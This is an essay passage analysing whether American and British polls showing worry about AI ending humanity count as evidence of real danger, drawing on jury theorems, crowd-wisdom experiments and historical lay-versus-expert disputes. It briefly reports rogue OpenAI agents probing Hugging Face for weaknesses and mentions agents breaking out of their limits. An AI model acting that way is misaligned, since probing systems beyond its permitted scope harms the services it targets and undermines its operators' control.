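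A convincing test would be to show a film about rogue AI to people chosen at random and question them again weeks later. Comparing people who watch such films with people who don't would prove little, because those who already fear AI may be more or less likely to watch.

Timing is another reason to doubt that fiction explains the polls. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, so by 2023 Americans of every political view had had nearly four decades to see it. A cause that has barely changed since then can explain why some people are always worried, but not why worry has risen in one group and stayed level in another. Fiction more likely shapes how people picture the danger after something else has alarmed them.

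An idea can appear in a story and still be true. In 1960, Norbert Wiener warned that machines might pursue a goal in ways their makers had not intended. He illustrated this with the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and floods the house because he can't make it stop. The story isn't evidence about AI, but the soundness of Wiener's argument doesn't depend on it.

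### Warnings from the top and a split between the parties

People also take opinions from those who seem to know more or who are on their side. An *elite cue* is a signal of opinion from a politician, company leader or other prominent figure. The autumn of 2026 was close to a natural experiment in such cues, an event that researchers did not arrange but that lets them compare opinion before and after. The Express Tribune reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for slower development of advanced AI, while President Trump dismissed warnings about threats to human existence. The Politico and Quinnipiac polls followed. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also came out after a week of warnings.

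On the day of the Politico poll, The Express Tribune also reported that rogue OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Any rise in worry that month could have come from the warnings, the incident or both, which weakens the experiment. However, Quinnipiac University Poll described the share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good as little changed between March and September.

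The political split is more revealing. YouGov (2023) found almost no difference between left and right when it asked Americans about AI ending the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned then rose from 42 to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Other 2026 polls found gaps in the same direction, including a March YouGov survey about technology in general and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

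| Poll | What people said | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned about some technology ending humanity | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% |
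| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are "very serious" | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% |

An AI system that escaped human control would be equally dangerous to liberals and conservatives. If both groups started from similar views and were responding only to evidence about that danger, their worry should have changed in roughly the same way. When only one group's worry changes, the most likely reason is that the groups are listening to different people. Political scientists have found on many subjects that once leaders disagree along party lines, voters who follow politics tend to accept what their own side tells them and reject the rest.

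But the split in the YouGov figures does not show which side took its opinion from party cues. Suppose that evidence about AI raised concern equally among liberals and conservatives. If party cues also pushed liberals up and conservatives down by equal amounts, then a 19-point rise among liberals and a one-point fall among conservatives mean that the evidence added 9 points to each group and the cues moved each by 10. Conservative opinion would then look flat only because the two effects nearly cancelled out. The figures are also consistent with conservatives having received no cue, in which case the evidence added nothing and the cues account for the whole liberal rise.

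Some evidence suggests that people don't simply repeat their leaders' views. Sixty percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and 44 percent of them wanted to pause development, although Trump had dismissed the danger. The political gap also began to open before the September warnings, so they cannot have created all of it. Clearer Thinking's study of 16 AI worries, by Travis M., found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern in October 2025. By March 2026 there was a nine-point gap on the broader question about technology.

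Several other things could have driven liberals and conservatives apart:

- Liberals may trust the Trump administration less to regulate AI. Someone who expects weak regulation has a reason to expect more danger, even if their view of the technology itself has not changed.
- The two groups use AI differently. In March 2026 YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of very liberal Americans had tried AI, compared with 61 percent of very conservative ones, but only 18 percent used it regularly, compared with 28 percent. Regular users may come to like AI and judge it safer for that reason. Or people who dislike it may stop using it.
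- Different people may be calling themselves liberal. YouGov's comparison is between groups, and a group can become more worried because worried people have joined it.

If company leaders have seen alarming things in their laboratories, even a worry that the public borrowed from them has some connection to the danger. Sjöberg found that experts responsible for managing a hazard usually rate it much lower than the public does. Leaders who warn about their own products break that pattern, which makes their warnings harder to dismiss, but they could still be advertising how powerful those products are. About half of the Politico respondents thought the leaders believed their own warnings, and 26 percent called the warnings marketing.

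### What people learn from using AI

In 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of frequent AI users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used it. Frequent users may have learned something alarming from the products. A more probable explanation is that people who follow the news about AI are more likely both to try it and to hear warnings.

In the March 2026 survey, 43 percent of Americans who had ever worked in technology were concerned that some technology would end the human race, close to the 41 percent of all Americans who were. Few people who have worked in technology have built advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what specialists think. But if general technical experience made this fear seem foolish, a smaller share of them should have been concerned.

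More Americans have tried AI, but their trust in it has not grown. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 percent in the year to March 2026. Seventy-six percent thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, about the same as a year earlier. Young adults are among the most likely to have used AI, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reported that their excitement about it had dropped.

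When a chatbot invents a fact, its user gets evidence mostly about reliability. The mistake might even suggest that AI is too clumsy to take over anything. Such mistakes are more relevant to deployment, because they show that companies release systems whose behaviour they can't fully predict. They would be common whether or not a future system could escape control, so they should raise the estimated chance of escape only a little.

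Reports of rogue agents pass the test better, since an agent that broke out of its limits is a small-scale instance of what people fear. Such reports should be rarer if AI is easy to control. But the public hears of them through the news, and the strength of its reaction may have little to do with how serious the event was. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) set out to explain why events that technical experts consider minor often cause strong public concern. So even when an incident is good evidence of danger, the amount of worry it causes may not be a good measure of that danger.

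### Distrust of the people in charge

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Only 3 percent had a lot. The public may know more about this cause of worry than about any other.

People can draw on years of working for managers and buying from large firms to judge whether a company with impatient investors and fast competitors will cut corners. Americans have also watched social media companies promise to protect their users' privacy and then fail to do so. How companies behave is part of the danger, because even a very capable system is much less of a threat if its makers test it properly and keep it away from anything important. If the companies had a long record of admitting faults and delaying unsafe products, more people would presumably trust them. Distrust therefore depends at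 least partly on how companies behave, which also affects how likely loss of control is.

People can also distrust company leaders and still believe their warnings. A car dealer trying to make a sale has less reason to lie when saying that a car's brakes might fail than when saying that the car is safe.

But distrust probably explains only a modest part of the worry. Sjöberg reports that trust typically accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in perceived risk across many hazards. He says one study found a much stronger link because it measured trust and risk with similar questions. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues discuss an influential finding in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*: trust in authorities matters only when people feel they know little about a hazard. Many people are in that position with AI, but later research has given the finding mixed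 support.

Sjöberg thinks another kind of distrust matters more, which is doubt that science has all the answers. People with this doubt may consider the experts honest and still expect them to miss something. They have a good case on AI, since specialists disagree about whether people could lose control of it.

Some distrust of AI companies would exist whatever they did. Sjöberg cites a study of four Western European countries in which people's general trust in others predicted their perception of risks better than their trust in those responsible for a particular hazard. Many Americans who distrust AI leaders may distrust the heads of banks and drug companies just as much. Pollsters could check this by asking the same people about leaders in several industries. If people distrusted AI leaders no more than the rest, the 74 percent would be evidence about how Americans see big business more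 than about AI. If they distrusted AI leaders much more, it would be worth finding out what they have noticed.

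## Count the independent judgements behind a majority

Company leaders' warnings, news of rogue agents and old films reach millions of people at once. If those people tell a pollster they are worried, they may only be repeating a handful of judgements. This could easily have happened in September, since the Quinnipiac University Poll opened its release by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. To weigh the 73 percent, we need some idea of how many separate judgements are behind it.

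### Why a large majority can be strong evidence

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting majorities. His *jury theorem* applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are independent, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the chance that another is. If these assumptions hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (keeping the number of voters odd, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

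If each person is right 51 percent of the time, the majority of 1,001 people is right about 74 percent of the time, and the majority of 10,001 about 98 percent. On average, 1,001 voters cast about 510 correct votes, ten more than half. Chance typically moves that number by about 16 in either direction, so the correct side loses its lead about one time in four. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the chance variation grows only with its square root.

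By the same arithmetic, if each of 1,001 voters is right 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than a coin flip, the majority is right only about 26 percent of the time. Adding more voters makes the majority even less likely to be right.

If a thousand independent people were each right 51 percent of the time, the share giving the correct answer would nearly always fall between 48 and 54 percent. Poll results are seldom that close. A result of 73 percent means either that people are right much more than 51 percent of the time or that something pushed them in the same direction, and we can't tell which from the size of the majority.

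### Errors with a common cause

People who have never spoken to each other can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another but does not make the votes independent. Jurors still think with the same concepts, sit in the same hot, noisy room and hear the same witnesses, so if one juror believed a convincing liar, the others probably did too.

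One way to defend the theorem is to hold the shared causes fixed. Among jurors who all heard the same witness, any remaining differences in judgement may well be independent. But if that witness was lying, most of the jurors are probably wrong, so the assumption that each is right more than half the time fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension, because the more shared causes we hold fixed, the more likely we are to have picked a case where the evidence misleads everyone.

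Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for such cases, and concluded that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Suppose the shared evidence is sound on 80 percent of questions, where each person is right 70 percent of the time, and misleading on the other 20 percent, where each is right only 40 percent of the time. One person is right 64 percent of the time overall. A huge crowd is nearly always right when the evidence is sound and nearly always wrong when it misleads, so it is right about 80 percent of the time, and adding another million people would not improve that.

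### The effective number of judgements

A standard formula in statistics shows how much information a group loses when its members make similar errors:

effective number of judgements = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. The effective number is the size of an independent group whose average would scatter around the truth as widely as this group's does. Variance measures that scatter. When errors are independent, the variance of the average is one person's variance divided by n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r.

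| People asked | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 2,064 | 95 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Any number, however large | at most 100 | at most 10 | at most 3.3 |

The Politico poll questioned 2,064 people. If the correlation between their opinions is only 0.1, together they carry about as much information as ten independent opinions. This effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so a survey of every adult in the country would still be worth only ten independent opinions. As a rough guide to the effect on Condorcet's result, the majority of eleven independent voters who are each right 51 percent of the time is right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for 1,001 such voters.

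The reason for the ceiling is easier to see if everyone copies a commentator. Suppose half the population follows one commentator and the rest split evenly among five others, and that all six made up their minds separately. Two people picked at random have the same source 30 percent of the time, so r is 0.3. The whole population then counts as 3.3 independent judgements, rather than six, because half of it follows the same commentator.

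Pollsters make a similar correction to show how precisely a survey measures what people think. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a design effect of 1.67 for its summer survey, which means that its 1,320 interviews were about as informative as 790 from a simple random sample. The correction does not show whether Americans are making the same mistake, and a larger sample would not show that either.

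The formula assumes that everyone's errors are equally large and that people don't consistently err in one direction. If people always overestimate new dangers, the average of even a million independent judgements will be too high. The formula also applies to averages of numerical estimates, whereas Quinnipiac's respondents chose among levels of concern. The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows r for beliefs about AI and extinction, so the 0.1 is an illustration. To measure r, researchers would need many similar questions with known answers, so that they could see how often people were wrong together.

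### Whether a copied belief counts

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief that someone took from another person adds anything to the evidence. Adam Elga thought it completely uncontroversial that a further opinion matters only so far as it is independent of those already counted, but Jennifer Lackey rejected this in 2013. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett illustrates the dispute with a logic exam in which Beth works out an answer and Chad copies it. On Lackey's view, Chad may have checked Beth's reasoning, or at least judged that she is good at logic, and then his agreement does support her answer. She accepts that his agreement adds nothing if he copied blindly, but attributes this to his irrationality rather than his dependence on Beth.

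Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by how it struts, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody misapplies. If one of them says the chicken is male, the probability that it is male is 90 percent, and it is still 90 percent if they all say so. Barnett explains that once we have heard one verdict, we can predict the rest with certainty, and an opinion that is fully predictable from those we already know adds no evidence.

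This test also applies to Lackey's careful copier. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad corrects half of her mistakes without changing any of her right answers. If he hands in the same answer as Beth, the probability that it is right rises from 83 to 91 percent. If Chad were as accurate as Beth and had worked alone, choosing the same one of two possible answers, it would have risen to 96 percent. So people who think critically about a warning before accepting it add some evidence, though less than if they had reached the same conclusion by themselves.

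David Estlund argued in 1994 that opinion leaders do not necessarily destroy the independence Condorcet needed, and that deferring to a good one can make voters more reliable. But we may still learn nothing from followers beyond what their leader thinks. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. His answers are often right, and we can't predict them with certainty. But once we know Beth's answer, all we can learn from his is how the die landed. Likewise, if party supporters usually repeat their leader's opinion of AI and depart from it at random, their opinions add no evidence about AI to their leader's.

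Some of the public's worry does better on Barnett's test. Most of President Trump's voters saw a risk he had dismissed, which nobody could have predicted from his view alone. Their answers must reflect something else, though it may be another shared source, such as AI company leaders' warnings about their own products.

### What happens when people see each other's answers

The average of a crowd's guesses is often more accurate than most individual guesses, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested whether this still holds when people know what others guessed. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money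 for getting close. Between rounds they saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's individual answers on two more, and nothing on the other two.

When students could see one another's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, which made the range a worse guide for an outsider. The students' confidence rose more than it did when they couldn't see the other answers. Anyone who took their agreement and confidence as signs of knowledge would have been misled.

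*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a larger experiment with a more encouraging result. Becker and his colleagues recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as estimating the number of sweets in a jar. Most were in networks of 40, where they saw the average answer of their connections and could revise their own answer twice. When everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of answers shrank by 43 percent, but individual error also fell by 23 percent and the error of the group's average by 10 percent. In a control group that revised without seeing anyone else's answers, individual error fell by only 3 percent and the group's average did not significantly improve. The networks probably did better because people who began closer to the truth changed their answers less, and so drew the others towards them.

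The researchers also built networks in which one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. The group then moved towards that person's answer. The error of the group's average fell by 43 percent when this move was towards the truth and rose by 19 percent when it was away from the truth.

Becker thinks that Lorenz and colleagues had too few groups to detect the improvement. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation for such conflicting results in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that how influence should be shared depends on people's first guesses. When a few wild overestimates pull the simple average far from the truth, giving one person extra influence tends to help. Without such outliers, groups did better when influence was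 equal.

Public opinion on AI probably resembles the network with one well-connected person more than the one where everyone is equally connected, because a few company leaders and politicians reach nearly everybody. Whether the public ends up nearer the truth then depends mostly on whether those few are right. Even in the equal network, the improvement in Becker's experiment depended on accurate people being harder to sway. That is plausible when people are guessing the number of sweets in a jar, but those with the firmest opinions about human extinction may not be the best informed. Lorenz and colleagues note that opinions also converge when people learn from polls and the mass media what others think. Someone who reads that 73 percent of Americans are concerned may become more concerned, and then be counted in the next poll.

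### Looking for the answer that beats expectations

Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. They know it is a large, historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to get the right answer from a crowd like this. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The researchers then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the crowd predicted.

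Suppose 60 people out of 100 say yes and 40 say no. Those who say yes can't think why anyone would disagree, so they predict that 85 percent will say yes. Those who say no know about Harrisburg but realise that many people don't, so they predict 70 percent. On average, people predict 79 percent yes and 21 percent no. Since 40 percent actually say no, "no" is surprisingly popular, and the method chooses it over the majority's answer.

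Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. Its advantage was clear when art professionals judged whether a work was worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30 percent chance of getting this right, but the majority was right only 10 percent of the time. Everyone leaned towards a low price because they knew that expensive art is rare, so the vote counted this one shared fact once for every person on the panel.

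A pollster could use the method on AI, because it doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. The 2023 Rethink Priorities survey happened to collect suitable figures. The share of respondents who believed there was a serious chance of extinction from AI within ten years was four percentage points lower than the median respondent guessed, so the method would have favoured the answer of the majority, who did not hold that belief. But such a small gap is weak evidence for a conclusion about human survival, and the survey is now old.

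The method has deeper problems. Prelec and colleagues promise only the best answer given the evidence that respondents have. Somebody in a large crowd will know about Harrisburg, but perhaps nobody alive knows whether people will be able to control an AI system built in 2040. The method also assumes that respondents know roughly how opinion would divide under each possible answer. They would need to know how many Americans would worry about AI if it were safe, which is the missing half of the likelihood ratio. Nobody could test the method on similar questions first, because there is no stock of settled predictions about human extinction. Once headlines report that 73 percent are concerned, respondents can repeat that number as their prediction, and the informative gap between actual and predicted opinion disappears.

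### How many judgements are in the 73 percent

Condorcet's theorem applies only to answers that can be right or wrong, and "somewhat concerned" is not clearly either. If we generously count everyone who expressed concern as voting that AI seriously endangers human survival, then 73 percent of Americans are right if it does, but only about a quarter are right if it doesn't. For the theorem to support trusting the majority in both cases, most Americans would have to be unconcerned if AI were safe. That is doubtful, given how much of the worry comes from dread, dislike of AI and distrust of big companies.

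So average reliability may well be below one half, but a worried majority can still be evidence of danger. Suppose that 73 percent of people would worry if AI were dangerous and 65 percent if it were safe, and that the prior probability of danger is 10 percent. Each person then has only about a 39 percent chance of being right, because AI is probably safe and most people worry anyway. Yet worry is slightly more common when AI is dangerous, so it still raises the odds of danger a little.

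How much a worried majority raises the odds of danger depends almost entirely on how independent the respondents' judgements are. With these invented rates, 2,000 independent respondents, 73 percent of them worried, would multiply the odds by about five trillion, while ten with the same share worried would multiply them by about 1.16. The larger figure isn't credible, because it assumes that we know both rates precisely and that respondents have nothing in common that could mislead them.

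Public worry would be evidence against the danger only if people were more likely to worry about safe AI than about dangerous AI. This could happen if clumsy chatbots alarmed people with obvious mistakes while a more capable and dangerous system seemed helpful and reassuring. But anyone who treats public worry as evidence of safety has to show that this is happening, and low average reliability does not show it.

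The number of separate judgements probably also depends on which part of the worry we look at. Beliefs about what future AI will be able to do come from relatively few sources, while beliefs about how companies and employers will use it draw on more varied experience. A nurse in Ohio and a warehouse worker in Texas may both have heard about the risk of extinction from the same interview, but if each has watched a different employer rush a faulty AI system into use, they have separate evidence about how employers behave. Pollsters could find out how common such first-hand evidence is by asking worried respondents what they have seen for themselves and what they have only heard.

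## Check the cases in which lay people corrected experts

People without scientific training have sometimes been right about a hazard when officials were wrong. These cases are probably the best reason to think the public could know something about AI that specialists have missed, so it matters what those people knew and how they knew it.

### Sheep on the wrong soil

In early May 1986, thunderstorms dropped radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where farmers graze sheep. British officials at first called the effects negligible. On 20 June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and said the ban would last three weeks.

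The forecast was based on how quickly lambs excrete caesium. Nisbet (2026) explains in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days. Tests in May had found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and the limit was 1,000. A lamb at that level would drop below the limit in about a week, provided it ate no more caesium. Government scientists assumed it wouldn't, because they expected the soil to bind the caesium and keep it out of new grass. Their evidence came from lowland clay, but the hills of Cumbria have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. The grass took it up and the sheep went on eating it. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and the last controls ended on 1 June 2012.

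On the last few farms, the restrictions lasted about 450 times as long as officials had forecast. But the number of farms under restriction in England and Wales had fallen by around 90 percent by August 1990. Only eight Cumbrian farms were still restricted when *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012) recommended ending the scheme. A few sheep were still above the old limit, but the Food Standards Agency lifted the controls because it had recalculated the danger to people who ate the meat and found it very low.

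The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* and found they had corrected the scientists on several practical matters. In one experiment, scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in to see whether the bentonite reduced contamination. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Hill farmers knew there was very little of this grass and that the lambs would strip it in days, which would also harm the next year's flock.

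Wynne does not report that any of the farmers foresaw the mistake about caesium. It became clear over the next two years because the readings stayed high. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known how long the contamination would last and had warned the government at the time. If they remembered correctly, officials could have avoided the error by listening to other scientists.

Many farmers also believed that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nuclear plant on the nearby coast, where the authorities had hidden the extent of a fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the proportions of two forms of caesium matched Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were partly right, but they had weaker reasons than for their warning about the fences. One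 pointed out that the worst contamination lay where steam from the plant's cooling towers met the hills, and others argued from the secrecy after the fire. They would probably have suspected Sellafield wherever the caesium had come from, so their suspicion is much poorer evidence than their warning.

### Leukaemia in Woburn

Parents in Woburn, Massachusetts, faced a harder question, because childhood leukaemia can take years to appear and doctors can seldom say what caused it. The city drilled two new wells in 1964 and 1968. Kennedy reports in *Stalking Woburn's mystery killer* that people in East Woburn complained almost immediately that the water smelled and tasted bad, and that one of them, Anne Anderson, wondered whether it had caused her son Jimmy's leukaemia. Anderson and her minister collected other families' cases and mapped them. In 1979, tests found trichloroethylene, an industrial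 solvent, and other chemicals in both wells, and the authorities closed them.

Doctors diagnosed leukaemia in 12 Woburn children between 1969 and 1979, and six lived within six blocks that the wells supplied directly. *Lessons from Woburn* describes a packed meeting at city hall in 1981, where residents expected the state to confirm that the water was to blame. State officials agreed that there was more leukaemia than expected but had found no link to a known hazard. The health department's own paper, *Childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts*, noted that the chemicals in the wells were not known to cause leukaemia, though it could not rule the water out. The cause was hard to establish partly because officials had no measurements of the chemicals from before May 1979, by which time children had been drinking the water for years.

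A cluster of illness can arise by chance, and drawing its boundary after seeing where the cases are can make it look more striking. A fairer test is to count the cases that appear after someone has pointed out the cluster. At the expected rate of about 5.5 cases over 17 years, Woburn would have had roughly two between 1980 and 1986, but doctors found nine. This is good evidence that the parents had noticed something real, though it does not show that the water was responsible.

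Researchers at Harvard then linked the wells to childhood leukaemia, using estimates of how much of the well water had reached each neighbourhood, as Northern Kentucky University's *Spatial Analysis in Public Health* explains. Critics worried about bias because volunteers from the town had carried out the health interviews. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* later compared 19 children with leukaemia to 37 similar children without it. The odds that the mother had received contaminated water during pregnancy were 8.33 times as high for the children with leukaemia. With so few children, however, the range of uncertainty ran from 0.73 to 94.67, so the data were compatible with no effect or a huge one. The department also found a statistically significant trend of risk rising with estimated exposure.

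The parents were right that the water was bad and that too many children were ill. They were probably also right that the two were connected, but it took specialists, a model of the water system and many years to establish even a probable link. The sociologist Phil Brown used Woburn as his main example in *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination*, where "popular epidemiology" means the work communities do to detect a hazard and look for a solution. He was interested in how lay people and professionals disagree about things such as how much statistical certainty to require. A parent deciding whether to let a child drink the water can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a scientist would want before announcing a cause.

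### Patients in drug trials and the taps in Flint

In the late 1980s, medical researchers testing AIDS drugs wanted tidy trials, with patients taking either the drug or a placebo and avoiding most other treatments. The sociologist Steven Epstein studied the activists who told these researchers that people facing death would not behave this way. Some patients pooled their pills so that everyone would get some of the drug, and others secretly took additional medicines. The activists knew this because many of them were patients or had friends in the trials. Their point mattered even to researchers who cared only about good data, because a trial can produce wrong results when patients secretly break its rules. By the early 1990s, activists were sitting on the committees that planned trials, and researchers had relaxed some of the rules about who could join and what else they could take. Knowing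 how patients behaved did not tell the activists which drugs worked, so they still needed the trials.

The best-known recent case is the water in Flint, Michigan. The city switched its supply to the Flint River in April 2014, and residents soon complained about the water's colour, smell and taste. Officials assured them it was safe, but nobody had treated it to stop it corroding old pipes. In 2015 residents sampled their tap water for researchers at Virginia Tech, who found high levels of lead. A local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, then showed that the share of young children with raised lead in their blood had roughly doubled, and in October the city went back to its previous supplier. People can't see, smell or taste lead in water. The brown water that alarmed residents came largely from rusting iron, which was a sign that the water was corrosive. Residents had good evidence that something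 was wrong with the supply, but they needed laboratory tests to learn how serious it was.

### What made the lay people worth hearing

The people in all four cases could see something that was missing from the official account, such as how hill sheep behave in an enclosure or what patients do with their pills at home. They also had a lot to lose by being wrong. Most of what they said was specific enough to check. For example, the farmers said that fenced sheep would lose condition, and the scientists could check this by observing the sheep over time.

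The farmers' warning about the fences is now beyond dispute, whereas the cause of the Woburn leukaemias is still only probable. The speed of the feedback seems to explain the difference. Farmers learn within weeks whether their sheep are thriving, and they have seen sheep do well and badly many times before. In Woburn, the illness could take years to appear, most children never got it, and families had no earlier outbreak to learn from.

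Having a stake makes people pay attention, but it can also give them a reason to believe something false or to care about something other than the danger. When the Food Standards Agency proposed to end the sheep controls, some farmers, mostly Welsh, objected. They accepted that the meat was safe but feared that shoppers would not. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) describes a battery additive from the 1940s whose users and makers campaigned for it after scientific advisers had found that it had no significant effect. The director of the US National Bureau of Standards lost his job because of the campaign, though he later got it back. The users had money at stake and experience of the product, but experience is only useful if it lets people compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. A driver who is pleased with a battery after using an additive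 can't know how long the same battery would have lasted without it.

### Whether these were lay people at all

Collins and Evans also make the main objection to using such cases in support of public opinion. They think "lay expertise" is a contradiction in terms. On their account, the Cumbrian farmers were experts without certificates, who had spent decades learning how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills and whose knowledge was as specialised as any scientist's. Wynne had therefore observed a dispute between two groups of specialists. They call the farmers' kind of knowledge *experience-based expertise*, which people gain by living or working with something. It is found in small groups, and nobody has it just by being a member of the public.

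They illustrate the difference by imagining that, just before the accident, a group of London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms as a weekend retreat and kept the farmers on as managers. As owners of the sheep, the financiers would have a right to be consulted, but they would still know nothing about sheep. Similarly, living below a dam does not in itself give someone an understanding of its concrete.

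Collins and Evans distinguish two main levels of expertise. People with *contributory* expertise know enough to add to the work of a field. People with *interactional* expertise know enough to discuss the work seriously with those who do it, but not to do it themselves. The farmers had plenty to contribute, but they could not put it in terms that government scientists would accept, and the scientists made little effort to learn the farmers' terms. The AIDS activists got further because they learned the language of medical research. Two groups can combine their knowledge if only one learns the other's language, and in Cumbria the scientists should have done so.

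The objection also counts against many people with degrees. Collins and Evans base authority on experience of the particular subject, so a scientist who comments on another field has no more authority than any other citizen. An eminent chemist who signs a statement about the dangers of AI therefore counts as a member of the public, and so does a bridge engineer who dismisses those dangers.

They also warn that people can be misled by what they see with their own eyes. In July 1984, Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel. Television viewers saw the flask survive, and the board's chairman said that anyone still unconvinced would never be convinced. Other experts noticed that the board had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Either, if present, could have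 made the crash worse. Five months later, American agencies crashed an airliner to test a fuel meant to reduce fires. Viewers saw the plane burn and concluded that the fuel had failed, although the fire was less severe than it looked and some passengers could have escaped. Someone who watches a video of a chatbot making threats is in much the same position, because the video does not show how many attempts it took or what the user typed beforehand.

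This objection is persuasive about Cumbria and the drug trials, but it fits Flint less well. Collins and Evans say that experience does not count as expertise if anyone could master the activity at once, such as lying in bed in the morning. Noticing that tap water is brown takes no more skill than that. The Flint residents' reports were valuable because they lived where the water was and the officials did not. So a large part of the public can know something useful without being experts, as long as they have direct access to it. This does not help a national poll about human survival, because no respondent has more direct access to the event than anyone else.

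### Wynne's reply

Wynne thinks his critics have misunderstood his argument. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, Wynne (2008) says he is mainly asking who gets to decide what the question is, not whether farmers or scientists knew more. He denies having said that the public knows better than scientists. He claims that "publics know better than you think they do" and that they know some relevant things better than the experts.

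Wynne objects when officials turn an argument about a technology into an argument about its risks, because anyone who still objects then appears to have misunderstood the science. People who oppose genetically modified crops may accept every laboratory result and still want to know who will own the seeds, or whether the experts are exaggerating how much they can predict. Collins and Evans would send such concerns to the political system and keep the technical question for specialists. Wynne replies that the two can't be separated so neatly, because deciding which technical question to study is already a choice about values. He argues that any citizen is qualified to take part in that choice, though not that any citizen can estimate the chance of an explosion at a nuclear power station.

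With that last point, Wynne concedes most of what Collins and Evans were asking for, at least for someone who wants to know how dangerous AI is. Wynne's reply supports a public role in deciding what to investigate, but it gives no reason to treat 73 percent as an estimate of anything. It still has some bearing on the facts, because experts can correctly answer a question that is too narrow. The scientists in Cumbria may have been right that bentonite binds caesium, but they had not asked whether a farmer could use it on sheep that roam for miles. Similarly, engineers could show that an AI system always stops when an operator presses a button without ever asking whether a hospital that depended on the system would dare to press it, which a nurse might think of first.

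### The complaints nobody wrote about

We know these stories because the lay side turned out to be right, at least in part. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that conflicts between local knowledge and expert accounts have become "favored sites" for research on why the public is unhappy with experts. Sociologists have less reason to study a town whose residents wrongly blamed the water for an illness, or officials whose good advice everybody followed.

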